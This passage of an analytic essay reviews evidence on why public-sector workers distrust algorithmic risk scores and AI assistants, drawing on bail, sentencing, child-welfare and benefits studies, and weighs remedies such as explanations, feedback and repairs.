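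The social worker is also better placed to judge a transcript than a screener is to judge a risk score, because she was at the meeting and can compare the transcript with her memory the same day. This quick feedback should help her learn when to trust the tool. But some social workers spent hours checking the output and others only a few minutes. Parker also points out that a slight, persistent gender bias in summaries would be harder to notice than a plain falsehood.

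Blame and workload could still damage this relationship. Social workers take full responsibility for what the tools write and could face professional or legal consequences for errors they miss. Most were enthusiastic anyway, so responsibility alone does not seem to produce distrust, at least while workers benefit from the tool and have time to check it. But one manager wanted to test whether AI could let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. If such plans became targets, staff would have less time to find errors but would still be responsible for them. Parker also warns that a single well-publicised mistake could lead the whole sector to abandon the technology.

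A 2025 report by the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, is more pessimistic about AI in state and local government. It argues that AI can make work more stressful and give individual employees more responsibility, because they have to correct its mistakes. In one survey it cites, more than 75 percent of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way. It also describes how New York City's chatbot told journalists that an employer could take a share of workers' tips, which federal law forbids. The report draws on news stories, research and private discussions, and does not measure how much employees trust these tools. Most of its examples concern problems with the tool in use, so they suggest why new distrust might arise more than they show that old distrust has carried over.

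Old and new distrust may be hard to tell apart if a new tool repeats an old failing. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could follow families' progress through the case notes of a large Canadian child-welfare agency. The models could help to flag progress and departures from the plan, but they missed developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise, which is where practitioners would have wanted help. The study used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that could run locally to protect the data, and current models may do better. Still, a caseworker who had complained that a risk score ignored context could make the same complaint about an assistant like this one, and others might mistake her description of a new fault for an old prejudice.

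An agency could test whether distrust of a new assistant carried over from the previous tool or came from the new tool's errors by asking staff how often they expect it to be right, once before they use it and again after a few weeks. If distrust has carried over, people who had the most trouble with the previous tool should have lower expectations from the start. If the new tool's errors are responsible, expectations should fall during those weeks, mainly among the people who found errors.

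## Is the distrust warranted?

A caseworker may expect a tool to mislead her and be right. If the tool is poor, her distrust protects the families she deals with, and if it is good, she may be throwing away useful information. The argument that distrust does harm has three premises:

1. The tool predicts its target better than workers do.
2. That target is what the decision should turn on.
3. Workers' departures from the tool add no useful information.

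If all three are true, a worker who departs from the tool more often because she distrusts it will make worse decisions. The argument applies only to distrust that changes decisions. Most of the relevant studies can show how much departures from a tool improve or worsen decisions, but not how many of those departures came from distrust.

### Does the tool predict better?

The research that followed Meehl's book makes the first premise plausible for statistical tools in general, but selective feedback makes it hard to check for a particular tool in use. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and a tool would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people. Of the 80 the judge releases, 12 miss court or are arrested again (15 percent), including nine of the 70 whom the tool would also have released. The tool's other ten choices are in jail, so their behavior on release is unknown.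 The tool's rate could be anywhere from 9 in 80 (about 11 percent), if none of the ten would have missed court or been arrested again, to 19 in 80 (about 24 percent), if all of them would have. The court's records therefore can't settle whether the judge or the tool predicts better.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares 62 judges with an algorithmic tool, using 37,855 bail cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Some outcomes were missing, and the share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0 to 98 percent depending on whether the most or least favourable assumptions were used to fill them in.

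The court assigned cases to the judges on a given shift more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. If one judge releases nearly everyone below a certain risk score, that judge's cases show how often the whole group misses court or is arrested again, including people whom stricter judges would have detained. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from the more lenient judges to estimate how the tool would have performed at each judge's own release rate. Fixing the release rate matters because a strict judge could otherwise look accurate just by releasing few people.

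On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the tool's would have, an increase of about 15 percent. The judges had seen the tool's recommendations, so this compares judges who had the tool with the tool alone. The estimate depends on the extrapolation, but several other methods of extrapolating gave similar results. The first premise looks sound for this tool and this court.

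The evidence from child protection is less clear, partly because investigations lead to removals. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the data. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) first calculated that the Allegheny tool alone would have been correct for 51.0 percent of children, compared with 46.5 percent for workers using the tool. The county then supplied corrected data and advised the researchers to change how they identified children and excluded active cases. When Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in an *Extended Analysis*, the tool was correct for 48.4 percent of children and the workers for 50.4 percent. They concluded that they could not tell from the data which was more accurate, even at predicting the outcomes the tool was designed to predict.

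### A randomised trial in Colorado

One way around the problem is to judge decisions by an outcome that the agency does not control. *Better Together?*, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports a trial that used hospital records for this purpose. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports to the child-protection agency of a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Workers could see the risk score for a random half of households. Households reported again during the trial kept their original assignment.

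The tool was similar to Douglas County's and likewise did not use the new report. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and could choose whether to consult the score. They wrote the score down in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

The scores contained information about danger to children. In the control group, where teams could not see the scores, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. This partly answers the Allegheny screener's objection that a removal score only predicts what the agency itself will do.

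Grimon and Mills combined six types of hospital visit, including injuries and emergencies that better care might have prevented, into an index of harm. Access to the tool lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who did not. Hospital admissions involving an injury fell by 21 percent, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13 (p = 0.068).

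These results are encouraging but not conclusive. All six types of visit became less common, but none of the changes was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in the full sample. Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes in advance, but not the method for combining them. They also found no clear change in removals or repeat reports, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large effect on removals.

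When the teams had access to the score, they chose different children to investigate at each level of risk. They still investigated about 30 percent of reports and did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so they were not simply following the score. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had access to the tool, compared with 6 percent when it did not. The children whose cases the teams closed also came to less harm, which suggests that teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

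The meeting notes suggest how this happened. Teams with access to the score were somewhat more likely to mention custody, siblings, and whether a problem was new or old. Grimon and Mills think the score spared workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new report meant in light of it. Nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. However, the trial cannot rule out that almost any number would have helped by reminding teams to consider the family's past.

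Workers can benefit from a score without obeying it, which matters for the argument against distrust. Among children with the top score of 20 whose cases the teams closed, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's average when the score was hidden, but only 0.1 above it when the score was visible. Teams that could see the score were already catching many of the children whom a rule of investigating every 20 would have caught. Grimon and Mills also simulated leaving every decision to the tool. Even on assumptions that favoured the tool, outcomes were no better than those of workers who had access to it.

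Low compliance is therefore a poor measure of the harm distrust does. The Colorado teams would have lost the tool's benefit if they had distrusted it enough to stop opening it, or to stop thinking about what it showed. The trial did not test this, since very little is known about what the workers thought of the tool.

### Is the target what the decision should turn on?

The Colorado teams also had legal reasons to depart from the score. State law required them to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no record and the child's score was low. But a long family record did not justify an investigation if the new report described nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. Both decisions depended on the current allegation, which the tool did not use, so even a perfect prediction of removal would not have settled them.

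As with the Swedish job programmes, a child at high risk will not necessarily benefit from another intervention. The agency had already investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children in the year before the new report.

A sentencing tool that predicts reoffending can conflict with a judge's other aims. Virginia's tool gives young defendants higher risk scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are less mature and may be less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 from jail or prison than older defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the ordinary guidelines. This was true whether or not the tool recommended diversion.

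Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Young defendants' probability of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', compared with an actual increase of about 4 points after the tool was introduced. According to the published version's abstract, strict adherence would also have reduced incarceration overall. Whether the judges were right therefore depends partly on how one weighs fewer people in prison against harsher treatment of the young, which a more accurate risk score would not settle.

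Not every departure from the tool can be defended in this way. Among defendants whom the tool did not recommend for diversion, judges in Virginia were also about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with similar risk scores and recommended sentences. A worker who overrides the tool for reasons other than accuracy may be pursuing an aim that the law recognises or one that it forbids, and override records do not show which.

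The second premise is strongest for bail. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law directs judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear or be arrested again, which is what the tool predicts. Some judges may have had other aims, such as being lenient to the young or stricter about violence than about missed court dates, but these probably explain little of the judges' poor performance. The results were similar for defendants of different ages and races, and for different kinds of misconduct.

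### Do departures add useful information?

The fault in Allegheny County's early system made it possible to test whether workers can recognise a bad score. After the tool was introduced, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, as if the family had no record of a certain kind, so some screeners saw incorrect scores. Most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores for cases up to December 2017 and checked whether decisions had followed the displayed scores or the correct ones.

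Workers' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones, although the workers had never seen the correct scores. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated nearly 60 percent of the cases whose score should have been higher, and about 30 percent of the others. Their concern seems to have been justified, since after investigating, the agency opened a case for more than half of the children whose scores had been too low, but for only 15 percent of the others in that range.

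Workers were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of the cases that the tool had mistakenly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 66 percent of all the cases it marked. The lower rate shows some resistance, especially as workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject the label. In a fuller analysis of the same fault, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw signs that the label had led workers to conduct some needless investigations, but with only 41 wrongly labelled referrals, they could not be sure.

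The fault depended partly on the characteristics of the case, which weakens this evidence somewhat. Families whose scores were too low may have been more worrying in ways that any competent screener would have noticed. Workers could also look at the original records, which were often correct when the score was not, and many had learned to assess calls before the tool existed. Newer staff might have caught fewer errors, since *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that their decisions stayed closer to the scores.

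Before the county introduced the tool, it investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have qualified for mandatory investigation, and afterwards it investigated 71 percent. The workers seem to have taken some account of the scores while still making their own assessments. Those assessments would have protected them from the fault whether or not they distrusted the tool, so the episode supports checking the case file more than it supports distrusting the tool.

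### Overrides and racial disparities

Workers' departures from the Allegheny tool also reduced the racial disparity in investigations. In the corrected figures from Stapleton and colleagues, investigating every child the tool rated high-risk would have meant investigating 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children in discretionary cases, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers who had the tool investigated 50.2 percent of Black children and 43.1 percent of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

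Some of that difference could arise because following the tool alone would have meant investigating more children overall. De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided this by holding the total number of investigations constant. Following the tool alone would then have meant investigating 66 percent of referrals involving Black children and 51 percent of the others, compared with 62 and 53 percent under the workers' decisions. The gap was still smaller for the workers, 9 points instead of 15.

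De-Arteaga and colleagues found a gap of about 9 points before the tool arrived as well, so the workers may have just gone on assessing families much as they always had, though some may have been correcting the tool's bias. In a summary of the original study, GroupLens (2022), a research group at the University of Minnesota, quotes a worker who dismissed a prison record from ten years earlier because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today". A worker who discounts old records will reduce a racial gap if those records are more common among Black families, even if she never thinks about race.

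Other evidence, from Rittenhouse (2026), suggests that introducing the tool narrowed the gap between Black and white children in both investigations and removals. This is compatible with the finding that the tool would be more unequal on its own, because Rittenhouse compared decisions made with the tool to earlier ones, while the other finding compares them to a hypothetical policy of always following the tool. But Rittenhouse's result conflicts with De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that the gap hardly changed. The two studies used different data and methods.

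In the Colorado trial, workers without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children. With the score, they investigated the two groups at similar rates. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that human judgement is fairer than the score. The smaller gap does not prove that decisions were better, since that depends on which children were actually in danger.

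### When overrides make decisions worse

The evidence on bail judges gives the strongest support for the third premise. The judges overrode 18 percent of the tool's recommendations, including more than half of its recommendations to detain. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool would have at the same release rate, while the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all judges made overrides that were no better than random.

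Judges in this court had fewer chances than hotline screeners to learn important information that the tool had not used. A screener has usually spoken to the caller. The judge typically decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report listed all the facts that the tool had used and a few that it had not, such as details of the charge or signs of mental illness.

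The better judges used those extra facts well, while the others were misled by them, for example by giving too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, whereas the better judges paid more attention to mental health, drug use and money.

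The two groups had similar years of experience. Practice alone evidently does not teach a judge when to override.

In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges departed from the tool because they could assess risk better than it did. They built an alternative risk score from court records that predated the tool. If judges were correcting the official score's mistakes, they should have been more lenient to people with lower alternative scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence of this leniency.

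This evidence against the judges is weaker than it first appears, because the alternative score used only recorded facts, such as age, offence and previous convictions. It could be used to test whether judges weighed those facts better than the official tool did, but not whether they had learned something in the courtroom that went unrecorded. Even the best model explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending, so judges may have had useful information that the models did not include, or may only have believed they did. Introducing the tool did not clearly reduce reoffending, including for the judges who responded to it most.

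### When doubt helps and when it costs accuracy

The third premise is too broad, because the same worker's doubts can help in one kind of case and do harm in another. When a worker and a tool disagree about a yes-or-no decision, one of them must be right. If the tool is right more often overall, it must also be right in most of their disagreements.

Suppose the tool would be right in 425 of 500 cases and the worker in 400, and they disagree in 75. The tool is then right in 50 of the disagreements and the worker in 25. She will get 425 decisions right if she always follows the tool and 400 if she always overrides it.

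But suppose that 20 of the conflicts involve a relative who no longer has contact with the child, and that she is right in 15 of these. If she overrides the tool only in those 20, she gains 15 correct decisions and loses 5, for a total of 435, which is more than the tool gets right on its own. If this specific doubt grows into distrust of every score, she also overrides the tool in the other 55 conflicts, where she is right only 10 times, and her total falls back to 400.

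Doubt is most likely to help when the worker knows a concrete fact that the tool lacks and that plainly affects the decision. Examples include a new injury, a violent step-parent, or a file that contradicts the score, as in the Allegheny fault. Such facts are common at a child-abuse hotline and scarcer in a bail court where the judge and the tool use nearly the same information.

A worker can be right to depart from an accurate score when the tool predicts the wrong thing for the decision. A judge can give a 19-year-old a lighter sentence without doubting that he may well reoffend. But the judge would be wrong to conclude that the score is unreliable and therefore ignore it for a 40-year-old whose risk does matter to the sentence.

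Doubt becomes a harmful habit when a worker's reason for it would apply to almost any score she disliked, and selective feedback makes such habits hard to break. The Douglas County teams that dismissed a high score because a family's problems were in the past were discounting the kind of information that predicted hospital visits in the other Colorado county. The bail judges who became stricter after one alarming case are another example, although they were reacting to a defendant, not the tool.

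Making workers follow a tool more often does not necessarily improve outcomes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, and that they returned to normal soon afterwards. The election gave them a reason to follow the tool but did not help them tell which recommendations were sound, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

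## What restores trust or makes doubt more accurate

An agency worried about distrust can try to raise workers' trust in a tool or to make that trust match the tool's reliability in each case. These aims coincide if workers underrate a good tool in every kind of case. Otherwise, a measure that raises trust can make it less accurate.

Suppose a risk score is right for 90 percent of families with long local records, but for 50 percent of families who have just moved to the county. Using her own judgment, a screener is right 70 percent of the time in both groups. She follows the score for the established families and decides for herself about the newcomers, so with 100 families of each kind she gets 160 decisions right. Her agency dislikes the overrides and adds a fluent justification to every score. She finds the justifications convincing and starts following the score for everyone. She now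 trusts the score more but gets only 140 decisions right.

Some doubt is useful because it makes people check. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, participants who trusted the system more were more likely to follow its advice and use its explanations. Those who trusted it less looked at the underlying evidence more often. Trust was only weakly correlated with using explanations (0.26) and evidence (−0.29), but these results suggest that a campaign to raise trust could also reduce checking.

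Caseworkers may not notice how accurate a tool is. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about food benefits. Most of them also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set between 53 and 100 percent. The caseworkers' estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they agreed with a poor chatbot about as often as with a good one. On the easier questions, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct answers from 75 to about 30 percent. On the harder ones, caseworkers with a chatbot that was always right answered only 65 percent correctly.

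More trust would have helped the caseworkers whose chatbot was always right but done little for those whose chatbot was right about half the time. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) observes that research on decision support has mostly explained how people come to trust a system, not how to judge whether a particular recommendation deserves trust. Many of the proposed remedies also fail to help workers make that judgment.

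### Letting workers adjust the output

People who expect a tool to make mistakes may accept it more readily if they can correct some of them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested this in three experiments in which people forecast how high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

In the first experiment, 32 percent of participants chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76 percent chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In the second, 47 percent chose the model when they could make no adjustments, compared with 71 percent when they could adjust forecasts by up to 10 or 5 percentiles and 68 percent when the limit was 2. Participants seemed to want some control but to care little about how much.

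In the third experiment, participants saw how far off their first ten forecasts were, then went on to another round. Of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30 percent now chose to use it without changes, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. The second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen their own errors. In the next round, people offered limited adjustment also forecast more accurately than people offered unlimited adjustment, because they stayed closer to the model.

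These effects are large, but they concern only whether people use the model. In a further experiment, the researchers let people adjust the forecasts of an earlier participant who had no expertise. The share willing to rely on that person rose from 21 to 41 percent, about the same increase as for the model. People apparently accept advice more readily when they can adjust it, whether or not the advice is good.

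The participants were also students and online volunteers who had the same information as the model. A call screener may know something the model doesn't that justifies a correction much larger than two points. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites evidence that people who combine their own judgement with an algorithm's rely on the algorithm too much when their own insight is more valuable, and too little when their insight is less valuable.

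It is also unclear what adjusting a hotline score would mean. In Allegheny County, moving a score from 17 to 18 can change the recommendation, but moving it from 15 to 16 has no effect. The closest equivalent may be a limited number of overrides, which participants in the first experiment liked nearly as much as adjustment. But Virginia limits overrides, and some officers there get around the limit with written comments. No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested adjustable scores with public employees.

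### Explanations and warnings

An explanation should help most when a score is puzzling. If a screener can see that a score of 19 is based on the records of a father who has left, she can discount it without giving up on other scores.

The evidence on how to restore trust or make doubt more accurate is disappointing. Explanations did not significantly raise Dutch police officers' trust, and they made some job counsellors' decisions worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that explanations supporting an AI's answer have led people to rely on it too much, because they believe plausible text without examining it. It proposes showing such explanations only when a user's trust is low. This might stop workers from rejecting some sound scores, but it would also direct the most persuasion at workers who had good reason to doubt the software. No one appears to have tested this approach with public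 employees.

Explanations also don't help if workers understand the tool and object to what it does. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) spent two years studying the Midwestern agency where caseworkers raised foster children's ratings to protect their placements. The caseworkers could see everything that went into the tool's recommendation, but they still objected to what it measured and how the state used it. Saxena and Guha say that repeated conflicts with the tool produced "cumulative distrust". Knowing how the ratings worked also made them easier to manipulate.

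A warning about where a tool is weak has the more modest aim of limiting doubt to those weaknesses. For example, Moon and colleagues found that language models could not correctly identify which case notes concerned the goals in a family's service plan, especially in complex cases. A caseworker who knew this could still use the model for an overview and read the notes herself before judging progress towards a goal.

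Gosciak and colleagues suggest warnings and confidence scores as remedies but did not test them. They caution that earlier studies found limited evidence that warnings work, and that a warning can make people distrust accurate suggestions too. Confidence scores may not improve decisions if the person and the tool tend to make the same mistakes.

A warning about the particular case would probably work better than a general one. Douglas County's caseworkers already knew that the tool did not use the current report, but they mentioned this only when they disliked the score. A note such as "most of this score comes from an adult who may no longer live with the child" would give them something to check. It should appear whether or not the score matches the team's judgment. This is a guess based on the transcripts, and again there seems to be no recent trial with public employees.

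### Telling workers what happened

Workers have little chance of calibrating their trust in a tool if they never learn how cases turned out. Jones and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on a system after seeing that it was accurate, or after only reading that it was. An agency could therefore publish accuracy figures for staff who cannot see outcomes. But a single overall figure would not have helped the screener with the newcomer families, because she would have needed separate figures for the two groups.

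Reports on individual children could make matters worse, because a worker might count every high-scoring child who stayed at home as an error by the tool. She would learn more from comparing groups. Suppose she and her colleagues closed 200 high-scoring cases because they thought the children were safe, and 10 of those children later went to hospital with injuries. If 30 of 200 other children with similar scores also went to hospital with injuries, the workers were probably recognising something that the score missed. If only 10 did, their choices of which cases to close were probably no better than chance.

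Even this comparison can understate how well screeners chose their exceptions, because the agency will have investigated many families in the second group, and the visits may have prevented some injuries. An agency could avoid the problem by investigating a random sample of the cases that screeners wanted to close, but it would subject families to needless investigations to improve its statistics.

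Some feedback could arrive much sooner. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, caseworkers have 60 days to assess a family after the screening team sends the case on. The agency could tell the screening team what the caseworkers found, but only for cases the team did not close. Such feedback directly addresses the problem of selective feedback. Surprisingly, no trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested it with public employees.

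### Tools that workers help to design

Involving workers can reveal what they need before a tool is built. The best recent test with public employees comes from Colorado, where Magesh, Martin and colleagues worked with the staff who decide unemployment claims (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). They watched these adjudicators at work and saw that many kept their own lists of stock questions for claimants and employers. The researchers then built a language-model tool that suggests follow-up topics and drafts questions that the adjudicator can edit.

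Eight adjudicators then worked on past claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. All eight called the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes. But it saved an average of only four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Quality reviewers, who did not know which drafts had involved the tool, saw no clear overall difference. But the two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed wrote better questions with it.

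The sample was small, and managers helped choose the participants. The tool used a small language model that could run on the state's own systems, and newer models may save more time. Still, the trial shows that workers can approve of a tool that does not measurably improve their work. It did not test whether their approval would last, or whether people who distrusted an earlier tool would come to accept this one.

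Saxena and Guha describe a tool that caseworkers kept using and valuing. The Midwestern agency developed it in-house and called it 7ei, for "seven essential ingredients". A team meets regularly to score each case in seven areas, such as the child's exposure to trauma, the child's relationships, and the support available to carers. The tool tracks these scores over the life of the case and links them to the team's notes. If the score for "regulation" falls, meaning something is triggering serious distress, the supervisor consults a clinical specialist and the team agrees on what to do.

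The tool was simple, but the agency had to invest a great deal to make it useful. It continually trained staff in trauma-informed care, provided specialised supervision from a clinical supervisor and a nationally known expert, and set up new meetings where experienced colleagues advised caseworkers. Only one member of each team had to learn the scoring rules, so the others could concentrate on the family. The meetings that Saxena and Guha observed lasted an hour or more, while Douglas County's teams had about twelve minutes for a referral.

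This is encouraging evidence about what caseworkers find useful, but 7ei does not predict outcomes or recommend decisions, so the evidence does not show how to restore trust in a tool that does. Saxena and Guha report better outcomes in some cases, based on staff accounts and without a comparison group. They also interviewed mainly experienced staff, because most case managers leave within two years.

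Caseworkers had learned where 7ei was of little use. Even if a family made every change the team recommended, the district attorney's office might still oppose the child's return because of the parents' past. Saxena and Guha call the resulting attitude "informed mistrust", which is close to calibrated trust. They warn that caseworkers might abandon the tool if such cases happened too often.

Support may have to continue after a successful launch. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* evaluated a chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers. The chatbot improved their accuracy by an average of 40 percent, but they tended to use it less over the course of a 14-week pilot, perhaps as much because the novelty wore off as because they lost trust in it.

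### Repairing or withdrawing a faulty tool

If distrust comes from bad scores, the obvious remedy is to stop producing them. In February 2026, the Dutch probation service stopped producing scores with OxRec, a tool that estimates whether a suspect or convicted person will reoffend. Officers used it when advising prosecutors and judges. Privacy-Web's *risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, which carries a statement from the justice inspectorate, reports that the software contained swapped formulas. The inspectorate calculated that about a quarter of recommendations misjudged the risk. The service used the tool about 44,000 times a year, which would mean roughly 11,000 misjudged risks each year.

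The inspectorate called for a quick repair or a temporary suspension, and the service paused OxRec on the day the report came out. It had used the tool since 2018, according to a set of parliamentary questions and answers, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026). Officers may therefore have worked with faulty scores for years. Nobody seems to have published evidence on whether they noticed or how far they trust the tool now.

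Researchers could use the pause to test whether distrust outlasts its cause. Before a corrected version arrives, they could ask officers how often they expect OxRec to be right, then repeat the question for a year or two. Under the simple model of accumulating trust, officers should recover their trust faster if they judge the corrected version only on its own record. The agency can encourage this by telling staff exactly what was wrong, when it changed, and how accurate the new version was in testing.

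The main objection is that admitting a fault can also spread distrust. Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) presented OxRec as the latest in a series of Dutch government rows over algorithms, so officials who had never used it may have become warier of their own tools. Concealing the fault would hardly be better, since workers would have no reason to judge the repaired tool afresh. A repair may also leave other objections in place. The inspectorate found that OxRec contained variables that could lead to discrimination, and correcting the formulas would not resolve that.

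### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table pairs each cause of distrust with the remedies that seem most likely to address it. The pairings are based on how the remedies work, and few agencies have tested them.

| Cause of distrust | What could help | What would probably not help |
|---|---|---|
| A software fault or old data | A repair that the agency announces to staff | A clearer explanation of the faulty score |
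| Facts that the tool lacks | Warnings about the particular case, and freedom to override | A reminder of the tool's overall accuracy |
| Hidden outcomes, or probabilities mistaken for errors | Reports on groups of similar cases | Permission to adjust the score |
| A target that does not fit the decision | A different target, or a narrower use of the tool | More accurate prediction of the same target |
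| Blame for the result | A change in how managers judge decisions | A better model |

A more accurate model does not solve every problem. If a Swiss caseworker's supervisor expects each jobseeker to find work by the predicted date, a more accurate prediction gives the supervisor more reason to blame the caseworker when a jobseeker does not. To prevent this, the employment service would have to keep the predictions out of her appraisal, or judge her on what she did with the information she had.

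### Advice that workers can ignore

Haim and Vaithianathan describe a dilemma for agencies whose tools lose influence, as the western county's seems to have done. If workers are free to ignore a score, it may change very little. To give it more influence, the agency has to build it into a policy or rule, but workers then have more to lose from each conflict and more reason to find a workaround.

Haim and Vaithianathan suggest a compromise in which a team would have to pursue every report with a high or very high score unless it gave reasons for not doing so. The team would still make the final decision, and the agency would learn why it disagreed with the score. They argue that the county's tool predicts removals better than the county's screening decisions do. They also think group discussion reduces the danger of automation bias, although other agencies may not screen reports in groups.

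Their figures suggest the presumption would be hard to apply. After the tool arrived, about 35 percent of the children in the county's reports had high or very high scores. In the main analysis, teams that consulted the score pursued about 40 percent of such cases. If that rate held throughout the county and teams kept judging as before, they would have to justify an override in about 21 of every 100 cases. A team discusses up to four reports in an hour, so it would write nearly one justification per meeting.

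Busy teams might respond with stock phrases, or they might investigate to avoid the paperwork. If they never used the override, the number of cases they pursued would rise from roughly 42 to 63 in every 100. Some of the additional families might need help. But the score does not use the current report, so the presumption would also apply to reports that describe nothing the law counts as abuse or neglect.

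Allegheny County similarly labeled some cases for mandatory investigation but let supervisors reject the label. After adopting the tool, the county investigated more of the highest-scoring cases, though not all of them, which suggests that a presumption can change decisions without ending discretion. The figures do not show whether the rule made anyone trust the tool more.

The dilemma may also be less severe than it looks. In the Colorado trial described in *Better Together?*, children came to less harm even though teams were free to ignore the score. An agency that looked only at compliance might have imposed an unnecessary rule. But the trial lasted less than a year and a half, so it does not show that voluntary advice remains effective over a longer period.

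A narrower presumption would be worth testing. It could apply only when a child's score is very high, as it was for about 17 percent of the children in the western county's reports, and the allegations would meet the legal standard if true. The agency should not cap overrides as Virginia does, because with a cap it would learn less about why workers disagree. It could check workers' recorded reasons against later outcomes, much as Rambjer did with Swedish caseworkers' reasons, and use the results to correct the tool or show teams which of their overrides were sound. But workers will have little reason to write honest explanations unless managers are prepared to defend a well-reasoned override even when the child later comes to harm.
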